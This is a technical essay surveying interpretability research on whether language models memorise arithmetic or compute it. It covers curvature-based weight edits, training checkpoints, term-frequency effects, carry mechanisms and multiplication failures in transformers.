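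K-FAC can underestimate the curvature of a mechanism that is rarely used. In an extreme case, an input pattern and a gradient pattern both occur only on the one token in a thousand that involves addition. If the squared strength of each is 1,000 on those tokens, each averages 1 over the whole text, and K-FAC multiplies the two averages to get a curvature of 1. But the patterns always occur together, so the true curvature is the average of their product, which is 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000 = 1,000. K-FAC would rank the addition mechanism level with a direction that has a strength of 1 on every token, although the mechanism's curvature is a thousand times higher. K-FAC makes the same error with memorized passages. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures their curvature in a second pass through the data.

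A language model can also learn a general method from a rare task. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with an artificial modular addition task. The task used 100 arbitrary tokens as numbers, which gives 10,000 problems, and the models were trained on half of them. When the task was frequent enough, the larger models also solved the unseen half, and they represented the numbers with periodic features. The smaller models did not learn the general method.

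Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified linear model. A network with limited capacity keeps the features with the greatest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of a task multiplied by the share of that task's variation the feature accounts for. A feature essential to a task that makes up 0.1% of the data therefore ranks no higher than one that matters slightly to every task. Average curvature ranks directions in much the same way. Huang and colleagues did not measure curvature in their OLMo models, so the link to the edit is an analogy. Their experiment does show that a model can learn a general rule for something it rarely needs.

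Bernstein and colleagues identify a related risk in a linear model they can solve exactly. If a useful feature varies too little in the data, its direction becomes mixed with the directions that hold memorized noise. Removing the flat directions then removes the feature along with the noise.

Their experiments with image classifiers also show that the results depend on the data used to measure curvature. They gave a tenth of the training images wrong labels and calculated the curvature of each layer exactly, without K-FAC. When they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images and edited the whole network, the most curved directions favoured the real task over the wrong labels. This separation broke down when they used a sample of all the training images. For language models, Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on general training text, so their ranking reflects how much each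 direction matters for predicting that text rather than for arithmetic.

### Experiments that could decide

One direct test is to measure curvature on arithmetic. If each sum has its own stored answer, then the directions for different sums should average out even in a sample that contains nothing but sums. If many sums share a mechanism, some directions should stay strongly curved. Bernstein and colleagues use a measure, the participation ratio, that could make this comparison precise:

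$$\Psi = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i c_i^2}$$

Here n is the number of problems and c_i is the amount that problem i contributes to the curvature in one direction. If all problems contribute equally, the ratio is 1. If only one contributes, it is 1/n. For the 45,451 subtraction problems with operands up to 300 and no negative results, the accounts of arithmetic lead to very different values:

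| What the direction serves | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| All the problems equally | 100% |
| Results between 150 and 180 | 9% |
| One stored answer | 0.002% |

Periodic neurons would fall between the first two rows if each responded strongly to a large fraction of the problems. A high ratio would not prove that the model has an adder, since a direction that merely makes number tokens more likely also helps with every problem. Researchers could therefore repeat the edit with curvature measured on some sums and test the model on others. If the model still solved the unseen sums, the directions it kept would contain something general that looks unimportant when curvature is measured on ordinary text.

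Researchers could also check whether the edit damages known addition neurons. The 28 neurons reused for sums, months and hours are in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, but the edit was made to OLMo-2, so researchers would first have to apply the edit to Llama or find the equivalent neurons in OLMo-2. They could then measure how much the edit changes those neurons' activations compared with other neurons in the same layers.

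Both models have 32 layers, so OLMo-2 may also form the sum around layer 18. If it does, editing layers 23 to 25 would leave that step intact, and the damage would be in later steps, such as refining the total or converting it into a token. Reading the total from the internal vector after each edited layer would show where it goes wrong. Reading it only before layer 23 would not, because the edit changes nothing up to that point.

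The edited model kept 95% of its score on BIG-Bench Hard's test of date understanding, which involves some calendar arithmetic. This is weak evidence that the edit did not destroy any adder OLMo-2 uses for dates. But the test is not designed to isolate addition, and OLMo-2 may not reuse its addition neurons the way Llama does.

The remaining test is to compare how much accuracy the model loses on common and rare sums after the weights are removed, as Merullo and colleagues did for facts. OLMo-2's training text is public, so researchers could count how often each sum appears with its answer. They would select sums that the original model gets right and pair common sums with rare ones of similar size and difficulty. They would need to treat round numbers separately, because a sum such as 30 + 60 is both common and easy.

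If the model had memorized individual sums, rare ones should fail first, as the names of chief executives did. If it had a general mechanism that it rarely used, the loss in accuracy should depend mainly on how hard the calculation is.

Neither Bernstein and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues ran any of these tests on a language model's ordinary arithmetic. Goodfire raises the possibility of training useful abilities back into the edited model, which could provide further evidence. If training on a few hundred sums restored accuracy on thousands of others, the model would probably have kept most of a general mechanism. If accuracy recovered only on the trained sums, the edit would have left little that the model could use to relearn the others.

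## What training history and training data show

Retraining an edited model would show what it can relearn, but its original training also provides evidence if researchers can examine earlier versions of the model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a set of open models in eight sizes, each with 154 saved checkpoints and a record of the text it had been trained on by each checkpoint. Nikankin and colleagues used the checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B to find out when its heuristic neurons formed and whether they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

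### Thirteen checkpoints

Training lasted 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Nikankin and colleagues examined the finished model and earlier checkpoints, 10,000 steps apart, back to step 23,000, the earliest of these at which they considered the model good at arithmetic. By then it had trained on about 48 billion tokens, or 16% of the total.

For each heuristic neuron in the finished model, the team checked whether the same neuron already matched the same rule at earlier checkpoints. The share that did rose gradually over training. Each earlier checkpoint also had some heuristic neurons that later lost their labels, but these mattered less. On average, the heuristic neurons that a checkpoint shared with the finished model achieved 79% of the faithfulness achieved by all the heuristic neurons at that checkpoint. The figure may have been lower early in training, because the average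 includes late checkpoints, which are bound to resemble the finished model.

The team then repeated the matched-neuron ablation at every checkpoint, using 50 correctly answered problems per operator. As in the finished model, removing 25 matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered accuracy much less.

This is good evidence against a late switch from a table to an algorithm. If the model had looked up its answers until step 80,000 and then changed to a general method, removing heuristic neurons at step 50,000 should have left most answers intact, since the table would still have supplied them. The gradual appearance of the neurons is weaker evidence, because a general method can grow slowly alongside stored answers. In the small network that learned to add modulo 113, a general method was growing this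 way well before the network's sudden improvement on new problems (grokking).

The analysis does not rule out a switch before step 23,000. The small network memorized in the first tenth of its training, and Nikankin and colleagues did not examine the first 16% of Pythia's. A language model may not follow the same timetable, but an early table of common sums could have formed and disappeared before step 23,000. Researchers could look for one in Pythia's 22 saved checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 22,000, though they would have few correct answers to analyze.

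Ablation would also miss a change in how the model computes the inputs to these neurons. The model could replace a table of last digits with a circular code while the same neurons kept promoting numbers that end in 8. Pythia-6.9B is a weak example too, since even the fully trained model gets most additions and subtractions wrong. The far more accurate Llama3-8B may have gone through a change that Pythia-6.9B never did.

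### Accuracy on common numbers

Before anyone had examined these neurons, researchers looked for memorization by comparing a model's accuracy with its training text. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-J and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile and asked the models questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 problems per operator.

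Their main measure, the performance gap, is the accuracy on the tenth of cases with the most frequent numbers minus the accuracy on the tenth with the least frequent. They ranked the cases in three ways: by the count of the first number alone, by how often both numbers appear within five words of each other, and by how often the first number appears that close to the answer. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J's results were:

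| Operator | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.7 points | 21.9 points |
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 79.3 points | 89.9 points |

For multiplication, the 77.6-point gap means accuracy was at least 77.6% for the most common first numbers and at most 22.4% for the rarest. Yet even the rare numbers appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times. Addition depended much less on frequency. If GPT-J did at least as well on the most common first numbers as it did on average, it got more than 71% of additions right when the first number was one of the rarest.

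Converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, showed no gap once the prompt contained eight examples. A general rule would be expected to produce this result, but GPT-J's accuracy of 99.6% left almost no room for a gap. For converting years to months, which requires multiplying by 12, accuracy with 16 examples was 56.7% and the gap was 58.7 points.

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason should do about equally well on rare and common numbers. They add that they are not making a causal claim and may have missed other explanations. Number size is the obvious one, since small numbers are both common and easy to multiply. But accuracy was more than 20 points higher with 24 than with 23, and those numbers are almost the same size. Divisibility might explain that gap, since 23 is prime and 24 is divisible by 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12.

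The size of the numbers can also produce larger gaps for pairs, so these gaps don't establish that GPT-J had stored particular problems. When problems are ranked by the first number, both groups include every value from 1 to 50 as the second number. When they are ranked by both numbers, the top group can fill with problems in which both are small, so the gap could grow even if the model had stored no problems.

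Biderman and colleagues repeated the test at successive Pythia checkpoints, counting only the text the model had been trained on by then. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a correlation between frequency and accuracy appeared after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers widened as training continued.

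A model that gets almost everything wrong cannot do much better on common numbers than on rare ones, so the correlation can appear only once accuracy rises, even if memorization began earlier. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did badly throughout training, even when given 16 solved examples. Arithmetic therefore depends more on model size than do the abilities studied in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), such as working out who receives a drink in a sentence about two people. Pythia models of different sizes tended to acquire those abilities after about the same number of tokens.

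The widening gap between common and rare numbers is evidence against a general multiplication method having taken over during training, because performance on rare numbers should then have started to catch up. The gap could still be a stage in learning such a method, since performance on common numbers would probably improve first.

### Tracing answers to documents

Counting numbers cannot show which texts a model learned from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated this for two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The ideal experiment would remove a document, train the model again, and see how the answer changed. That is far too expensive, so they used influence functions, which estimate the change from the finished model:

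$$I(x) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer, L(x) is its loss on document x, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A document scores high if training on it would make the answer more likely. Ruis and colleagues approximated H with EK-FAC, which refines the method Merullo and colleagues used to edit OLMo-2. To check the scores, they removed high-scoring documents from the data for a separate fine-tuning run. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

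For each model, they scored 5 million training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in all, on 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model solved two-step problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated slopes. Then the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical answers found in the top 500 |
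|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 2 |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0 |

In both mathematical cases, the answers to the separate steps came from different documents. For 13 of the 20 two-step problems, the researchers found answers to individual steps in the sample, but in documents that ranked below the top 500.

The influential documents often did similar arithmetic with other numbers. For slope problems, they also included formulas and code for calculating slopes. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others, whereas most factual questions each depended on a different set of documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many texts rather than retrieve answers.

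That conclusion applies better to the written steps of a solution than to the arithmetic within them. The models solved these problems step by step, and the influence scores cover the whole text of the solution. Most of that text sets out the steps, so a document can score high because it helps the model lay out a solution, even if it doesn't affect whether the model calculates 7 − 4 correctly. The researchers found that the format of the steps explained some of the correlation between questions, though they attribute most of it to the procedure.

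The method can also miss memorized answers to common sums. The year a particular library opened may appear in only a few documents, so each one matters a great deal. But if thousands of documents contain 7 − 4 = 3, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even if the model has stored that exact answer. A model could therefore have memorized a table of small sums even when each document has little influence.

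Ruis and colleagues say they could also be wrong if the models rely on rare documents that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens mostly misses. They consider this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and I agree, since such problems are common.

A more direct test would score training documents only by their influence on the token "158" after "226 - 68 =". If the answer came from a table, the influential documents should contain that problem. If it came from narrow rules, they should contain subtractions with results near 158 or ending in 8. If it came from a general procedure, they should contain many kinds of subtractions.

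### Number codes from text without sums

The periodic features that arithmetic uses have a different history, because models can learn them without seeing any arithmetic. Fu and colleagues trained their 300-million-parameter transformer on altered versions of its training text, then tested whether a linear probe could still read a number's last digit (0 is chance and 100 is perfect):

| Change to the training text | Probe score for the last digit |
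|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Sequences cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Sequences cut to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The row with one number per sequence is the most informative for the dispute about memorization. A written sum contains at least three numbers, so this model never saw a sum in training. It still learned part of the code for the last digit, and it scored 85.9 at telling odd from even numbers. What it learned must have come from the words around each number, not from stored sums.

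The waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which appear even in a simple count of numbers, remained after every change. Fu and colleagues call this convergent evolution, as when unrelated animals evolved eyes separately. Different models develop similar codes because they are trained on text with similar statistics. The codes gradually became stronger and more readable during training, without the jump seen in grokking. They also help with arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on long additions, the one first trained on unaltered text learned markedly faster than the one first trained on text with randomly replaced numbers.

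Training on sums alone produces the same code only under some conditions. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits each number into groups of three digits, so every token of the answer is a remainder after division by 1,000, much as in modular addition. In this setup, the networks reliably developed a code with periods of 2, 5 and 10. When the base was 15 instead of 10, the remainders that could be read out were those after division by 3, 5 and 15.

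When every number fit in one token, there were only about 500,000 different sums, and the results depended on the random seed and the training algorithm. With one standard algorithm, the network eventually generalized in only one of two runs. A network trained only on such sums may therefore never generalize beyond its training examples. Nikankin and colleagues also tested Llama3-8B on single-token sums, but a language model starts with representations of numbers that it has learned from other text.

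### Training on 210 calendar questions

Fine-tuning can show how training affects a mechanism that researchers have already described. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,074 questions about months, with offsets of up to 95, and it answered 36.3% correctly. They then trained a small set of added weights on the 210 questions with totals up to 24, keeping the original weights unchanged. Accuracy on all 1,074 questions rose to 71.9%.

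The training sharpened the periodic features the model already had. At layer 18, the fit between the model's vectors and ideal circles (R²) rose by an average of 0.23 for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, but only by about 0.04 for other periods. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model only to place the starting month and the offset closer to their ideal positions, with no feedback on whether its answers were right. Accuracy rose to 73.3%.

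Blurred circles do not explain why the original model failed. When Todd and colleagues copied only the sharpened features into it, accuracy barely changed, from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement, so fine-tuning must have changed something else that matters. It may have changed how the model converts a total into a month, because the original model made mistakes only when the total exceeded 12 and had to be converted.

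The trained model also improved on totals from 25 to 36, which were not in the training questions, so it did more than store 210 answers. It improved most on these totals and those in the trained range, which suggests that training strengthened something general, with the largest effect near the examples. A similar process during ordinary training would make a model more accurate on common numbers even if it used the same mechanism for all numbers.

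### Errors that would separate storage from tuning

Higher accuracy on common numbers is weak evidence that a model has stored the answers. Suppose a model finds the last digit of a sum by adding angles on a circle where the ten digits sit 36° apart. It will get the digit wrong if the total angle is off by more than 18°. If the common number 24 is placed exactly, but the rarer numbers 83 and 47 are each off by 10° in the same direction, then 83 + 24 and 24 + 47 are off by only 10° and come out right, while 83 + 47 is off by 20° and comes out wrong. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the model had memorized the common pairs, although it used the same procedure for all three sums.

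To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether the frequency of an exact sum matters after they have allowed for the numbers in it. They could fit the following model to the results:

$$\log\frac{p(a,b)}{1-p(a,b)} = u_a + v_b + w_{a+b} + \gamma \log(1+n_{a,b})$$

Here p(a, b) is the chance that the model gets a + b right, and n is the number of times that sum appears with its answer in the training text. The terms u, v and w account for the difficulty of each first number, second number and answer, whether it comes from size, frequency or anything else. If the model stores answers, γ should be clearly positive and errors should be scattered, so the model might miss 83 + 47 but get 83 + 46 and 84 + 47 right. If it uses a shared mechanism that is just better tuned for common numbers, γ should be close to zero, and a number the model represents inaccurately should cause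 errors with many different partners. Researchers would have to treat sums with a carry separately, because whether a sum has a carry depends on both numbers together.

GPT-J would suit this test because its training data, the Pile, is public and it makes enough errors to analyse. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, it got about 1,950 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 wrong. A γ near zero would not rule out a bag of heuristics, because rules about ranges and last digits also apply to many sums at once.

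Changing the training text would be more conclusive than analysing errors. Biderman and colleagues did this for gender bias. They went back to checkpoints 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and repeated the rest of training. The resulting models made fewer stereotyped choices. Researchers could test arithmetic in the same way by adding many copies of "83 + 47 = 130" to the text. If the model improved only on that sum, it would have stored the answer. If it also improved on 83 + 46 and 73 + 47, the extra copies would have changed something it uses for several sums.

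## Numbers longer than one token

Most neuron studies of language models used numbers that fit in one token. Longer numbers are a harder test because no table could hold all the answers. Pairs of six-digit numbers alone give 810 billion different additions. A general procedure could cover them all with a few rules about digits, if it can pass carries from one digit to the next.

### A carry that changes every digit

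In 4,768 + 5,237, the last digits add up to 15, and each of the other three columns adds up to 9 (6 + 3, 7 + 2 and 4 + 5). The carried 1 turns each 9 into a 10, so the answer is 10,005. If the second number were 5,231, nothing would carry and the answer would be 9,999. The last digit of the second number therefore affects even the first digit of the answer. People add from the right, so they know each carry before they need it, but a language model writes the first digits first, so it has to work out the carries before it writes anything.

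Long chains of carries are rare. A column's carry depends on the column to its right only when its own digits add up to 9, which is true of ten of the 100 possible pairs. With random digits, a model therefore needs more than the next column in only 10% of cases, and more than the next two in 1%. A model that only used the next column would do well on random sums and badly on sums chosen to require more.

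### How far ahead models look

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that language models look only one digit ahead. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, on sums of two three-digit numbers. Just before the models wrote the hundreds digit, linear probes could read the ones digit of the answer in less than 24% of cases. The team proposed that the models check whether the tens digits carry, and guess at random when those digits add up to 9. They then measured how often the models got the hundreds digit right in five sets of 100 sums:

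| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not add up to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the ones stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens carry by themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, ones carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, ones do not carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |

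The errors occur where the team predicted, but the models do better than guessing. A model that ignored the ones digits would carry equally often in the last two rows. If it carried 77% of the time, it would get 77% of the sums right in one row and 23% in the other. Whatever the rate, the two figures would add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral and 167% for Gemma, so both models must use some information about the ones digits. The probes could have missed it because they tested for the exact digit, while a carry depends only on whether the ones digits add up to at least 10.

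The overall accuracy is also weaker support for the rule than it looks. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that their rule would get 97.4% of the first digits right, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, and the rule would get only 95% right.

A slightly imprecise estimate of size, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would explain the pattern at least as well. In the two difficult rows, the numbers formed by the operands' last two digits add up to between 90 and 108, close to 100, where a carry begins. The one-digit rule predicts equally many errors for sums of 90 and 99, whereas an imprecise estimate predicts far more at 99. Sorting the existing answers by how far these sums are from 100 would distinguish the two explanations.

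Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as one token, and it got the hundreds digit right in all 200 difficult sums. It had trouble when a carry crossed from one token to another. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the second halves add up to 1,016, so the first half of the answer is 223 instead of 222. When the carry started in the tens like this and passed through hundreds digits that add up to 9, the model's accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply. Reliable arithmetic within a token therefore doesn't guarantee a carrying procedure that works for longer numbers.

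Adding more numbers is harder even when every number fits in one token. Without a solved example in the prompt, Llama-3-8B got 99.2% of sums of two three-digit numbers right, 59.5% with four numbers and 11.0% with six. On the four-number sums, it got the hundreds digit right 91.7% of the time and the ones digit 95.9%, but the tens digit only 63.5%. A model that combines a rough estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit should show this pattern, because the tens digit is wrong once the estimate is off by more than about five.

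### Carrying in small transformers

Researchers can see how a limited carrying procedure works by studying small networks trained only on addition. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers. They trained it on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, and it did well on new ones, so it could not have been just looking up memorized answers.

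The model handles each digit of the answer in its own stream, using three attention heads. For the thousands digit, one head adds the two thousands digits and ignores carries. A second distinguishes three cases for the hundreds digits: they carry, they add up to exactly 9, or neither. The third detects whether the tens carry. The MLP layer then maps each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations to a digit. Quirke and Barez think it has memorized all 60 results, though they did not test this. Switching off the first head raised the loss on questions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while switching off either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

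This procedure can look at most two columns ahead. The model reliably adds 45 + 55, where a carry passes through one column whose digits sum to 9, but not 445 + 555, where it passes through two. The model is hard to classify by the definitions in this debate because it applies one method to billions of sums, the method may contain a small memorized table, and the model fails on a predictable set of problems.

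The limit does not come from the transformer design. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes models that sort each pair of digits into "carries", "does not carry" and "depends on the next column", then resolve the uncertain cases over several tokens before writing the first digit. This lets them handle sums such as 555 + 448 = 1,003. Combining neighbouring columns in pairs would resolve 16 digits in four rounds, so a 32-layer language model has more than enough layers. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a simpler arrangement in two-layer models, where the first layer mostly adds digits and the second determines where to carry. He reports suggestive evidence of the same arrangement in three language models with 7 billion parameters.

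### Separate circuits for ones, tens and hundreds

Large models may also process each digit position separately, even when a number is a single token. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that respond to one digit position. They grouped problems by the digits at that position. For the ones place, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 are in the same group because both add 7 and 1. They gave each neuron a Fisher score, which is high when the neuron's activation varies a lot between groups but little within them.

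To test the high-scoring neurons, they copied their activations from one problem into another. With the ones-place activations from 261 + 512 = 773 inserted into 347 + 231 = 578, the answer should become 573. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the intended answer, with one digit changed and the other two intact:

| Model and operator | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
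| Llama-3-8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama-3-70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

Random interference would rarely change one digit to a chosen value and leave the others alone, so different neurons do control different digits. But these circuits are large. In Llama-3-8B, on average about 60% of the neurons in each layer belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% per layer that Nikankin and colleagues kept. The team also tried seven cutoffs for the Fisher score and reported the most effective one for each circuit.

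None of these problems involved a carry, so the team ran another experiment in which the inserted digit came from a sum with one. For example, they took the ones-place activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and inserted them into 347 + 231 = 578. If the circuit also passed on the carry, the answer would be 582, and otherwise 572. Over 200 such pairs, the answers without the carry gained much more probability than those with it. The team concludes that a separate mechanism handles carries.

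A model that estimated the sum at about 578 and then chose the nearest number ending in 2 would answer 582, not 572. The result may therefore mean that Llama-3-8B keeps the tens digit more reliably than it would if it only combined a rough size with a last digit. To confirm this, the team would have to separate pairs in which the nearest candidate is higher from pairs in which it is lower, because the averages mix the two.

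The experiments identify neurons for the columns but not the mechanism that would connect them into a general method of addition. Three sets of narrow rules, one for each digit, would produce the same results.

### Why the middle of a product is hard

In multiplication, the columns depend more on one another. In 12 × 34, the ones column contains 2 × 4 = 8, the tens column 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, and the hundreds column 1 × 3 = 3. Carrying the 1 from the tens gives 408. With two four-digit numbers, the fullest column adds up four products, plus a carry that depends on every column to its right.

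Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply three- to five-digit numbers, using up to 64,800 examples. Accuracy exceeded 95% on the first and last digits of the answer but fell to around 10% on the middle digits, no better than guessing.

Deng and colleagues explain this by how many input digits a shortcut needs. To find the last digit of 27 × 38, a model only needs 7 × 8 = 56. The leading digits fix the approximate size, which is usually enough for the first digit of the answer. No small set of input digits predicts the middle digits. The researchers conclude that models learn a series of mappings from symbols to symbols, starting with the simplest, and never learn the algorithm.

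The accuracy curve alone cannot establish that. The middle digits are also the hardest in long multiplication, so a network that had learned part of the general method would show the same curve. Another of their experiments gives better support. They trained the models on a rule that made every "product" four times too large, so that 13 × 10 equals 520. Compared with ordinary multiplication, accuracy was 1.7 points lower for Gemma and 0.7 points higher for Llama. The models gained little from already knowing what multiplication means, although a model that multiplied correctly and then learned to multiply the result by four might also do well.

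Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, learned more about the failure by repairing it. They trained two-layer transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with all numbers written in reverse, ones digit first. The network trained in the ordinary way got about 1% of products right but about 81% of individual digits, so an average eight-digit answer had one or two wrong digits. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest, and never the remaining four. A 12-layer network did no better, though the team also cites a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95%.

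The same small network reached 100% when its training examples at first included written working. The researchers removed a few more tokens of the working in each round until only the question and answer remained. To compare the two networks, they looked for the running total of each column:

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Here a_i and b_j are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, and the last term is the carry. The last digit of the running total is the answer's digit in that column, and the rest carries over to the next column. A linear probe could read this total much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one. The successful network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier token positions, and its second layer collected the results for each column. The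 network also represented digits with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as language models do, while the failed network showed no obvious pattern.

Bai and colleagues then trained a new network without any written working, but with the added task of predicting the running total at each digit. It got 99% of products right. So a two-layer transformer can represent a general method for multiplying four-digit numbers, but ordinary training doesn't find it. They attribute this failure to the long distances over which the network has to combine digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that these distances come from writing numbers in a line. When the digit products are arranged in a grid, each step needs only its neighbours, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. Both explanations imply that failure at long multiplication is weak evidence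 that a network can't represent a method for it.

### One step or written working

A model that writes out its working can add from the right, one pair of digits at a time, writing down each digit and carry. There are only 200 different steps, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. A memorized table of 200 entries would then be enough to add numbers of any length, as long as the model kept track of its place. The written steps would follow the general procedure for addition, but the model could still use narrow rules to compute each one. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, about 98% of 20-digit sums and 90% of 100-digit sums would be correct.

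Deng and colleagues measured how much intermediate steps help with two-digit multiplication. Fine-tuned models got 73.1% right in a single step and 86.3% with the standard written method. The best result, 98.3%, came from Egyptian multiplication, which uses only doubling and adding. For example, 13 = 1 + 4 + 8, so to multiply 24 by 13, one doubles 24 three times to get 48, 96 and 192, then adds 24 + 96 + 192 to get 312.

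Writing out intermediate steps helps only if each step is small enough for the model to do correctly. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model with about 10.6 million parameters that adds two numbers almost perfectly. For 983 × 43, the model correctly worked out partial products such as 900 × 40 = 36,000, but it then had to add all six products in one step and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. It scored zero on multi-digit multiplication, although it got the single-digit products right and placed the zeros correctly.

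Much larger models also have a limit in single-step arithmetic. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even frontier models fail at five-digit ones. Four-digit multiplication is therefore a useful test, and the paper introduces a set of 1,000 such problems.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding numbers with 1 to 100 digits, using 100 random sums for each length. Most models already made errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. The prompt asked for "just the answer", but a reasoning model can still work in hidden text first, and a long answer takes several tokens, each with its own pass through the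 network. The results therefore give an upper limit on what these models can do in one step. There appears to be no sound single-step test of long sums in the newest flagship models.

Progress on harder problems does not fill this gap. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning in a single pass. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics while the arithmetic it does in a single pass improves slowly.

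### What different errors point to

Because different mechanisms fail in different ways, wrong answers are evidence about how a model calculates. For 147 + 255 = 402, four wrong answers would suggest four different faults:

| Wrong answer | What is wrong with it | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| 302 | First digit one too low, the others right | A missed carry |
| 407 | One digit wrong by more than one | The sum or output of that column |
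| 399 | Close to the answer, but every digit wrong | The remainders, with the size estimate intact |
| 1,725 | The result of 1,470 + 255 | Digits lined up with the wrong partners |

A missed carry can produce a large numerical error, and an answer that is close to correct can have every digit wrong. Scoring answers only by their distance from the correct one would conflate these kinds of error.

An error of one in a single digit does not prove that the model missed a carry. GPT-J's answers that were 10 too low, for example, did not seem to come from forgotten carries. To recognize a missed carry, researchers have to look inside the model. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) does this for digits that are one too high or too low, by checking whether a probe can still read the column's correct sum before the carry is added. When it could, the model's internal vectors lay close to the boundary between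 two neighbouring digits, as if the model had dropped a carry, or added one too many, by a small margin. Other errors were scattered far from these boundaries, so column addition and carrying can fail separately.
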